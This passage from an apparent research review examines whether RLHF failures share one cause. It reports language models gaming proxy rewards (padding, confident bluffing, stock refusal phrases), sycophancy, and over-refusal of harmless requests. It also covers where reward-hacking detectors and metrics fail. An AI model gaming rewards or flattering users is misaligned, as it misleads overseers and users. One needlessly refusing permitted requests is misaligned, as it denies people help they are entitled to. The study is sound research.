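The third policy does better than a random mix of the other two. Sending 57% of requests at random to the second policy and the rest to the first would match the third policy's safety, but would answer only about 90% of harmless requests. The SFT data also differed between these policies, so the change in reward may not explain all of the improvement.

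### From refusals to safe completions

The threshold formula assumes that a model must either answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training objective that drops this assumption. The objective is based on whether the model's answer is safe, whereas earlier safety training was based on whether the user's request was acceptable. The new method combines SFT on reasoning about OpenAI's policies with a reward that penalizes unsafe answers by severity and gives credit for helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative.

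A numerical example shows why this can reduce refusals. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 if the request is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, while a refusal is always worth 0. General information without dangerous details is worth 0.6 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. If 40% of similar-looking requests are harmful, a full answer is worth −0.2 on average, a refusal 0 and general information 0.36. General information is therefore the best of the three, even though the policy can't tell which requests are harmful.

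OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI says controlled experiments also favoured the method. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), much recent work on training has similarly moved beyond bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

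### What the four tests show about refusals

Over-refusal appears after SFT alone in experiments by Bianchi and by Kim and Kim. Reward optimization therefore isn't necessary for it, and neither the narrow nor the middle reading can explain every case.

There is also fairly clear evidence that repairing the reward reduces these failures. Correcting the comparisons cut needless refusals from 100% to about 15% in OpenAI's internal evaluation, and Yao's revised reward lowered the hacking rate at every model size. Neither test held the policy's distance from the reference model fixed. The reward errors also had different origins. Vague instructions that make annotators too cautious fit the middle reading, while the missing examples of bad refusals fit the narrow one.

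Optimization pressure can push refusals in either direction. For a policy that treats a group of requests alike, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusal by

exp([qH − (1 − q)S] / β)

A smaller β makes refusals more common above the threshold and less common below it. Yao and colleagues kept β at 0.04 rather than varying it to test this, but they found that the smallest model's answers got worse during training on the asymmetric reward while its reward kept rising.

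Even under a perfect reward, a policy that confused some harmless requests with harmful ones could still do best by refusing them. A policy that always distinguished the two would gain nothing by refusing harmless requests. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur even when the policy interprets every prompt correctly.

The experiments on Llama 2 Chat show that both the system prompt and the amount of safety data affected refusals. Meta also trained the model against a safety reward model, but neither experiment varied that reward, so they can't show how much it contributed.

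## Do the failures move together when training changes?

Most of the experiments described so far measured only one or two of the failures. If all five share a cause, a change in training that strengthens or weakens that cause should make them all worse or better together. Testing this requires measuring several of the failures in the same models, which few researchers have done.

### A length penalty and its side effects

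Lamparth and colleagues measured answer length, calibration and sycophancy in the same training runs. They began with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and trained it with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers. To discourage padding, they subtracted a penalty of k points for every 100 tokens, so the training reward was

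r(x, y) − k · n(y)/100

where n(y) is the number of tokens in the answer. They tried k = 0, 4 and 8, training four times at each value with different random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Short-answer accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
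| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At k = 8, the changes in length, short-answer accuracy and all three confidence measures were statistically significant. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave way to pushback, showed no significant trend. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model already gave way so often that there was little room for an increase, though a rate near 60% could have risen or fallen.

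They call this result reward bias substitution. In their explanation, the penalty blocked one shortcut, so training exploited another feature that reward models overrate, confident wording. They didn't check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, and their results only partly fit the explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but higher confidence contributed only 4 of those 19 points. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which a reward for confident wording doesn't obviously explain. Accuracy on TriviaQA would also fall if the penalized models declined to answer more often. They think it unlikely that this happened, but they didn't measure it.

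The experiment partly supports the single-cause view, because the failures were linked through the optimizer and suppressing one made another worse. It also gives evidence against that view, because sycophancy didn't change and, without the penalty, confidence and accuracy were the same after RLHF as before. So optimizing an imperfect reward wasn't enough to damage calibration in this set-up, although longer training might have done so.

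On the repair test, the penalty reduced one failure, worsened a second and left a third about the same. A defender of the single-cause view could object that the penalty was a poor repair because it lowered the reward for every long answer, including good ones.

### How the penalty reaches other behaviour

Gaikwad's covariance formula suggests a simpler explanation for some side effects. For any feature g of an answer, the optimal policy's average changes with the size of the penalty at the rate

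dE[g]/dk = −Cov(g, n) / (100β)

A length penalty therefore makes a behaviour more common whenever answers with that behaviour are shorter than average, even if the behaviour doesn't affect the reward model's score. Suppose half of a policy's answers contain hedges, which add 20 tokens but don't change the score. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens gives the unhedged answers an advantage of 0.2 points. The penalty alone makes the policy sound more confident, raising the share of unhedged answers from 50% to 55% at β = 1, and to 69% at β = 0.25.

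Sycophancy can also be related to answer length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. But when the researchers measured endorsement by a yes-or-no verdict that each model had given separately, they found no reliable relationship with length.

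According to the formula, a length penalty should make such endorsements more common. The GRPO experiment wouldn't have detected this because it measured whether the model abandoned correct factual answers, so its finding covers only that kind of sycophancy.

Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and others in which a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for long answers became worse on both. They also cite Miao and others, who applied a similar length penalty during PPO and saw overcautious refusals late in training. Refusals are usually short, so the formula would predict that the penalty makes them more common. Miao's group showed examples of these refusals but did not compare their frequency with that in a policy trained without the penalty.

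### Sorting training steps by proxy and judge

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) classified changes between saved checkpoints instead of looking only at finished models. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and answered 64 prompts from HH-RLHF. For each prompt, Abahana compared the answers from two successive checkpoints and recorded whether the proxy reward and a Claude model's helpfulness score rose or fell.

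| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Label | All 1,920 comparisons | 256 from PPO with no KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose | Rose | Stable alignment | 100 | 26 |
| Rose | Fell | Reward hacking | 127 | 37 |
| Fell | Fell | Optimization collapse | 99 | 27 |
| Fell | Rose | Proxy under-alignment | 122 | 30 |
| At least one unchanged | | Stagnation or mixed | 1,472 | 136 |

In one case of reward hacking, a recommendation of something called "UberTax" replaced advice that named TurboTax and H&R Block. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, but Claude's score fell from 6 to 2, and the score from a second judge, an OpenAI model, fell from 7 to 4.

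Proxy overoptimization predicts the reward hacking in the second row, but it doesn't explain the optimization collapse in the third, where training failed even by the measure it was optimizing. (Optimization collapse is unrelated to mode collapse.) Subtracting a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty lowered the share of reward hacking from 14.5% to about 11%, though that reduction could have been due to chance. The penalty had little consistent effect on optimization collapse.

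Much of the classification may be noise. When the proxy score and the judge's score both changed, they moved in the same direction in only 199 of 448 comparisons (44%). Unrelated scores would do so about half the time. The judge scored each answer only once, and Abahana didn't repeat the training with different seeds. Hacking also didn't decline steadily as the KL penalty, β, grew. It made up 14.5% of comparisons at β = 0, 0.8% at β = 0.01 and 9.4% at β = 0.03, but the runs also differed in other ways.

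Abahana also used the earlier checkpoint to predict later hacking. Answers with more distinct words and less repetition were more likely to be followed by hacking, while those with more distinct word pairs were less likely. These results don't clearly show that loss of variety and reward hacking occur together. But the measures describe variety within one answer, so they can't detect a policy that gives everyone the same answer. Abahana presents the study as a way to diagnose training and doesn't claim that the rates apply to large models.

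### One flaw that produces several failures

A single error in the reward can cause two of the five failures. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. The best policy under this reward refuses every request in the same words, which is both over-refusal and mode collapse. After training with GRPO, a judge classed 48–53% of answers as reward hacking, depending on the model's size. With RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the figure was 67–68%. Both algorithms used the same reward, so the choice of algorithm also affected how common the failures were.

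Failures can also move together when training uses no reward. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Forecasting*) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad option. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises the user's instinct.

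Some datasets demonstrated only one failure in one subject, yet training GPT-4.1 on them also increased other failures. Across the experiments, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or failure. Before training, a language model read each dataset and scored how coherently the dataset pushed toward each failure. A dataset's highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that increased after training. Chen and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that narrow bad examples can teach a model a broadly misaligned persona that shows up in many situations.

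Failures that rise together are weak evidence for proxy overoptimization, because bad examples alone can produce the same pattern. Multiple-choice answers may also exaggerate the effect. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real training set, scores on their multiple-choice questions improved, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

Testing many failures doesn't show whether they move together if the tests use different models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures but chose a target model for each, such as Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy and Llama-3.2-3B for hallucination. A repair that worked in one of these two experiments wouldn't show whether the other failure also declined.

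### Correlations and general capability

Researchers can also look for correlations between failures without training a model. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) did this for Gemini models and found rank correlations of 0.40 between failures of sycophancy and truthfulness, 0.36 between sycophancy and refusal, and 0.32 between truthfulness and refusal. It concludes that failures cluster. However, it describes the link with refusal as a tendency toward compliance, which suggests that in many of the refusal failures the model answered when it should have refused, the opposite of over-refusal.

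General capability could produce correlations of this size. Suppose weaker models are worse at two tasks for unrelated reasons, so that each failure rate has a correlation of −0.6 with capability. The two failure rates will then have a correlation of (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36 with each other, even if nothing else connects them. To remove this effect, researchers can compute the partial correlation

(r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)]

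where A and B are the failures, C is capability and r is the correlation between each pair. In the example it is zero.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured C using the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their measure was the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores and had a rank correlation of 0.79 with results on MT-Bench, a test meant to measure how well answers match human preferences. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can therefore present an increase in capability as progress in safety.

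Differences in capability can also hide a connection between failures. In the Perez test, larger models sided with the user more often, while the larger models trained by Yao and colleagues hacked their reward less. If one failure had a correlation of +0.6 with capability and the other −0.6, capability alone would produce a correlation of −0.36 between the two failures. This could offset a positive correlation from a shared cause in training.

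Even with this adjustment, a comparison of a few dozen models is imprecise. For 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.66. Real models aren't independent, since many come from the same companies and use similar data. Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids much of this problem, provided that researchers also check whether its capability has changed. In the length-penalty experiment, steady MMLU scores indicated that it hadn't, at least on multiple-choice questions.

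### No study of all five

No published study appears to track all five failures on the same checkpoints. The table shows which failures the main experiments measured when they changed the reward or the way training optimized it.

| Experiment | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Mode collapse | Calibration | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Length | Yes | No | Yes | No |
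| Abahana | Yes | No | Within answers only | No | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | No | Stock refusals only | No | Yes |
| Slocum and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers who correct flawed rewards rarely check for side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none of those works measured the trained policy's confidence.

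The clearest pair in the table is mode collapse and miscalibrated token probabilities, which both improved when Slocum's group gave entropy more weight. Sharpening can cause both failures even under a perfect reward, so this pair doesn't support the narrow reading.

A fuller study could start from one SFT model, train it on several rewards at several values of β, and measure all five failures at matched distances from the starting model. It would need repeated runs, since the length penalty's effect on short-answer accuracy was uncertain even with four seeds. At k = 8, the confidence interval for that accuracy ran from 29% to 52%.

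### Separate mechanisms inside the model

A different kind of evidence comes from a trained model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the average activations with and without a given behaviour. The difference gives a direction, which researchers can add to the activations to encourage the behaviour or subtract to discourage it.

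Researchers found separate directions in models' activations for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without affecting the other two, and the pattern held across several model families. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) looks for subtypes within sycophantic agreement. Sycophancy, only one of the five failures, may therefore involve several mechanisms.

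Refusal seems to have a simpler structure. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models. In each model, removing one direction from its activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

Failures with separate mechanisms can still share a single cause in training, because one reward can strengthen many mechanisms at once. Suppose a reference model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its answers and praises the user in 20%, independently of each other. A biased reward gives 1 point each for agreement and praise. As in the Sydney example, the optimal policy does each 40% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.25. The two behaviours remain independent at every β, so whether an answer contains praise doesn't help predict whether it agrees. Their rates still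 rise together across checkpoints because the same optimization increases both.

A shared mechanism doesn't prove a shared cause either. A model could learn some refusals from SFT examples and others from a cautious reward, and produce all of them through the same direction. Steering experiments show which behaviours developers can change separately after training, but not which part of training produced them.

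The single-cause view places the error in the reward model, so representations there may matter more to this view than those in the policy. Beigi and others, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that answers exploiting sycophancy and answers exploiting length produced nearly the same internal patterns in a reward model. A detector trained on one exploit also recognized the other. This is some evidence of a shared weakness in the reward model, but it covers only two kinds of exploit.

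## Could one metric measure all five failures?

Developers could combine scores for the five failures into one number whether or not the failures share a cause, but the number would mean something different in each case. Psychologists call measurement reflective when one underlying quantity produces all the scores. For example, the number of words a person knows affects their scores on several vocabulary tests, so learning more words should raise all of them. In formative measurement, the scores make up the quantity. A cost-of-living index rises with rents or with food prices, and the two need not rise together.

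### The correlations that a common cause requires

In the simplest reflective model, the score for failure i is

xᵢ = aᵢF + eᵢ

where F is the common cause, aᵢ is the strength of its effect on that failure, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to the failure. If F and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, and the e's are independent of F and of each other, the correlation between two failures is ρᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Any four failures must then satisfy

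ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃

because each product equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. With strengths of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, all three products are 0.168. Suppose instead that reward hacking and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.56, mode collapse and calibration loss also have a correlation of 0.56, and every other pair has one of 0.1. The products are then 0.31, 0.01 and 0.01. All the correlations are positive, but one common cause can't explain them.

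Three failures are too few for this test. The correlations that *The Granularity Gap* found (0.40, 0.36 and 0.32) exactly fit a single cause linked to the three failures with strengths of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.54, but almost any three positive correlations would fit a single cause. Even with four or five failures, passing the test wouldn't identify the cause, since general capability could produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that each failure changes linearly with F, but some failure rates rise and then fall as optimization pressure grows.

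A formative index doesn't require its component scores to correlate in any particular way, so a developer can add up the five scores with whatever weights seem right. But two models with the same total may need opposite repairs. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and treats unreliable benchmarks and flawed rewards as related measurement problems, without claiming that they have one settled cause. It also audits ten models using public evidence, and recommends reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and governance disclosures separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

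A metric that detected a common cause would be more useful than an index, because a developer could use it to anticipate failures nobody had tested for. Researchers have proposed or used several quantities that might work.

### Distance from the reference model

The KL divergence from the reference model is the easiest candidate to compute because it requires no judgment of quality. In Gao's experiments, it predicted the gold reward only for a given proxy, since policies optimized against larger proxies earned higher gold rewards at the same divergence.

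KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a behavior has become more or less common. Suppose the reference model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. If a policy otherwise behaves the same, its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.10 nats whether it agrees 40% of the time or about 4% of the time.

A small KL does limit the damage training can have done. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2), which is about 22 percentage points at 0.10 nats and less than one point at 0.00015 nats. But this covers only changes from the reference model. If that model learned to flatter users or refuse harmless requests during SFT, a policy with zero KL does the same.

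A lower KL is not always better either. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained policies against a proxy learned from comparisons with a quarter of the labels reversed. Raising the weight of the KL penalty to 0.001 made training more stable, but raising it further lowered the final gold reward.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

The single-cause view suggests its own metric, Gaikwad's alignment gap:

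G(π) = E_π[r(x, y) − t(x, y)]

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes verbosity, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with evaluators as different strategies for exploiting this gap. Since the zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, researchers have to put both rewards on a common scale and track how the gap changes. The gap can widen without the answers getting worse, as in the earlier example of independent noise, so they also need to check whether the true reward has fallen.

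Abahana, who measured this gap with language-model judges, predicted later reward hacking from the earlier checkpoint's scores, reward-model uncertainty, KL, length and repetition. The method ranked a comparison that turned into reward hacking as riskier than one that didn't 82% of the time. However, only 6.6% of the test cases turned into hacking. At the chosen threshold, the method caught 79% of these cases, but only 17% of its warnings were correct. The training and test cases also came from the same prompts and training runs, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a new run.

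Averaging can also hide the gap. In 3 of Abahana's 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. The choice of judge matters too. During PPO with no KL penalty, two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of comparisons.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would miss some of the five failures. In the 70–30 question, the proxy and true rewards are both 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the gap is zero for every answer and therefore for every policy. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 29 points. The gap is also zero for a model that always prints 1 when the program rewards 1 and 2 equally.

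For sycophancy, the result depends on the stand-in for the true reward, since a gold model can share the raters' taste for flattery.

### Unusual internal states

*InfoRM* proposes a detector that needs no gold reward once a special reward model is available. This reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, S, before scoring it. Its training maximizes

I(S; Y) − κ · I(X; S | Y)

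where X is the text of the answers, Y is the rater's choice, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps predict the choice, and the second penalizes keeping anything else. The weight κ sets the balance.

Miao and colleagues found that overoptimized answers tended to lie far from the SFT model's answers in this compressed space. To measure this, they group the policy's answers into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on, and find the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest SFT answer. The cluster separation index is

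CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

where |Cᵢ| is the number of answers in the cluster. When they trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when they used their own reward model for training. They suggest using the index to decide when to stop training, but acknowledge that it lags somewhat and requires running the policy on test prompts.

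Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. Let μ be the average of the SFT answers in the compressed space and Σ their covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an answer s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the SFT answers follow a bell curve in every direction, D² has a known distribution, and the researchers flag any answer whose D² is so large that fewer than 1% of SFT answers would reach it. The metric, called MOP, is the share of the policy's answers that they flag. In tests on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

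In a comparison of distance measures on one of these models, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from the others. The earlier index uses Euclidean distance, which did not. Both papers also found that the method depends on the compressed space, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked if they were overly cautious, missed the point, or were wordy or repetitive. These criteria cover reward hacking and some over-refusal, so one detector may work for parts of two failures. Neither paper tested the detector on sycophancy, calibration or variety across answers.

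Judging by the formulas, it would often fail there. Suppose a policy gives everyone the same joke, word for word, and that joke is also among the SFT model's answers. All the policy's answers form one cluster at a distance of zero from an SFT answer, so the CSI is zero. If the joke is also close to the SFT average, the MOP is zero too. Flattery that was common after SFT would not stand out either. Because both metrics depend only on the text of an answer, they can't change when the policy gives that same text 99% probability instead of 70%.

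### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Developers often test the reward model instead of the policy. Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer above the worse one.

High accuracy in a reward model doesn't reliably predict a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and others in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. In experiments by Miao, Ding and colleagues, the new Mistral reward model was 73.6% accurate on human comparisons of helpfulness and the standard one 73.7%. But in GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting policies on the same kind of prompt, the policy trained with the new reward model won 75.5% of the time and the other won 8.6%. The new reward model did better on four other benchmarks, but only by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

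Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart scores are, which affects how hard the policy optimizes. It also gives little weight to rare answers. Average error would account for the size of the differences, but would still give little weight to rare answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and others (2025) showed that low expected error in the reward model can't in general guarantee low regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best one.

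A proxy can have a low average error and still fail badly under strong optimization. Suppose the true reward of every answer lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy matches it except on one answer, which has a true reward of 0 but a proxy score of 2. The reference model gives that answer once in 10,000 tries, so the proxy's average error is only 0.0002. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worthless answer relative to any other answer by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million. It then gives the worthless answer more than 99.99% of the time and loses nearly all the available true reward. At β = 1, the same answer would remain rare, so a low average error is more reassuring when optimization is weak.

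### A common formula without a common number

The covariance identity of Shapira and colleagues comes closest to measuring all the failures the same way. The formula is the same for flattery, padding and refusals, but each failure requires its own feature g and usually its own prompts. For example, agreement with a false belief can be measured only when the user holds a false belief, and needless refusals occur only on harmless requests.

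| Failure | What to measure | Prompts | An average over single answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding | Words that add nothing | Ordinary requests | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with a false belief | The user states a false belief | Yes |
| Over-refusal | Refusal | Harmless requests that look dangerous | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Squared gap between confidence and correctness | Questions with known answers | Yes, but it also depends on accuracy |
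| Token probabilities | Gap between probability and accuracy | Questions with known answers | No |
| Mode collapse | Entropy, or how often two answers match | The same prompt many times | No |

The two failures in the last rows don't fit the identity. If g is a fixed feature of single answers, its average under an equal mixture of two policies is halfway between its averages under each. A policy that always prints 1 has zero entropy, and so does one that always prints 2. A g that measured entropy would therefore average 0 for both policies and for their equal mixture. But the mixture has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so no feature of single answers can measure entropy.

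The argument also works for token probabilities. Let q be the probability that a policy assigns to answer A, which is right 70% of the time, and let the error be |q − 0.7|. The error is 0.3 for a policy that always answers A and 0.7 for one that never does. Mixing the two policies 70 to 30 gives q = 0.7, so the mixture's error is zero. Averaging the error over single answers would instead give 0.42.

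Developers can still combine the other features in a weighted sum. The identity gives the change in this sum, but covariances with opposite signs can offset each other. For example, the sum may not change if training makes sycophancy more common and needless refusals less common. Because developers, not the optimizer, choose the weights, the sum is a formative index.

### What a fixed test set can't show

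A developer who corrects one bias in a reward needs to know whether the correction removed the bias or replaced it with another. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish four main outcomes. In a successful repair, the true reward rises and no other irrelevant feature of the answers changes. In a contaminated success, the true reward rises but another irrelevant feature also changes. In bias substitution, another irrelevant feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In overcorrection, the true reward falls and no other irrelevant feature changes.

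They prove in their first theorem that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish these four outcomes. They construct four cases with the same test answers, original reward, repaired reward, true reward and β. Any score computed only from those answers and rewards is therefore the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward of each test answer. The cases differ only in their reference model, but the optimized policy has a different outcome in each.

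A much simpler example can produce two of these outcomes. Suppose a model can give a plain answer, a padded answer or a confident bluff, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The original proxy scores them 1, 2 and 1.5, and a repair for padding lowers the padded answer's score to 0. One reference model gives plain and padded answers equally often and never bluffs. The other bluffs 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between plain and padded answers. At β = 0.25, the optimal policies are as follows.

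| Reference model | Reward | Plain | Padded | Bluff | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never bluffs | Original | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Never bluffs | Repaired | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Bluffs 10% of the time | Original | 1.7% | 95.4% | 2.9% | −0.01 |
| Bluffs 10% of the time | Repaired | 37.6% | 0.7% | 61.7% | −0.24 |

The repair succeeds with the first reference model, but with the second the policy stops padding and starts bluffing instead. A test set with all three kinds of answer would show that the repaired reward still overrates bluffs, but not whether the trained policy will bluff, because that depends on the reference model.

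The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that every test set misleads. Its construction also requires test answers that don't come from the reference model, as is usual for reward-model benchmarks. With a large enough sample of the reference model's answers, a developer could weight each one by exp(r/β) and estimate what the optimal policy will do. But a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing an answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries, and in the previous example such an answer came to dominate the policy's output.

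Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias with five reward models. Across all the answers in one test set, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But only the correlation within each prompt matters when choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school maths, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

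Their second theorem shows that developers can identify which of the four outcomes occurred by measuring only the optimized policies. Developers train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, then compare the two policies' average true reward and their average for each feature on a list, or panel. This works if the policies differ in true reward or in a feature other than the targeted one.

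The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the same averages, but its assumptions are demanding. The policies must be exact solutions of the KL-regularized objective, no feature on the panel can duplicate a combination of the others, and developers must know both the true reward and which features are irrelevant to it. In practice, the researchers suggest using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two reference models from different families, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

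A panel of metrics can't detect flaws it doesn't measure. If developers track length, confidence and sycophancy, a repair that makes the policy refuse more harmless requests can still appear to have caused no new flaw. Lamparth and colleagues say that such a test can certify only that no substitution occurred within the panel. They also note that averages can stay the same while the distribution changes. A policy that always writes 200 words has the same average length as one that writes 100 words half the time and 300 the other half, so a panel of averages can miss mode collapse.

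### What each reading allows developers to measure

On the narrow reading, all five failures come from r − h, the reward model's departures from the raters' judgments. Developers could then use a single metric. They would ask the same kind of raters to compare answers from the current policy, estimate h from those choices, and calculate

E_π[r − h] − E_ref[r − h]

If the metric rose, the policy would be moving toward answers that the reward model overrates. The metric wouldn't distinguish padded answers from flattering or overcautious ones, but if the five failures share this cause, none of them could grow through optimization unless the reward model overrated some answers. Developers would still need new ratings of the policy's own answers, because accuracy on old comparisons doesn't measure the shift toward overrated ones.

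The middle reading also includes h − t, the raters' own errors, which new ratings from the same people can't reveal. In the earlier example where 60% of raters prefer agreement with a mistaken user, the metric above stays at zero while sycophancy rises. The average of r − t would in principle still cover everything, but computing it requires the true reward, which nobody can observe directly. In practice, developers need a separate check for each bias they suspect, such as verified facts for sycophancy and a list of harmless requests for over-refusal, and these checks cover only the biases that someone thought to include.

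On the wide reading, the true reward of single answers isn't enough either, because developers also care about variety and calibration across many answers. Let U(π) be the value of a whole policy to its developer. The shortfall from the best achievable policy,

max U − U(π)

would by definition include all five failures. But nobody can compute it without first writing down U, which means deciding how much variety is worth a small loss of quality, or how many needless refusals are worth preventing one harmful answer. For some questions, such as the capital of Australia, the right amount of variety is none.

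Once a developer has made all these choices, a single number can rank policies. That number measures how far each policy falls short of what the developer wants, and a large shortfall doesn't imply any particular cause. Two developers who want different amounts of variety could measure the same policies without error and still rank them differently.
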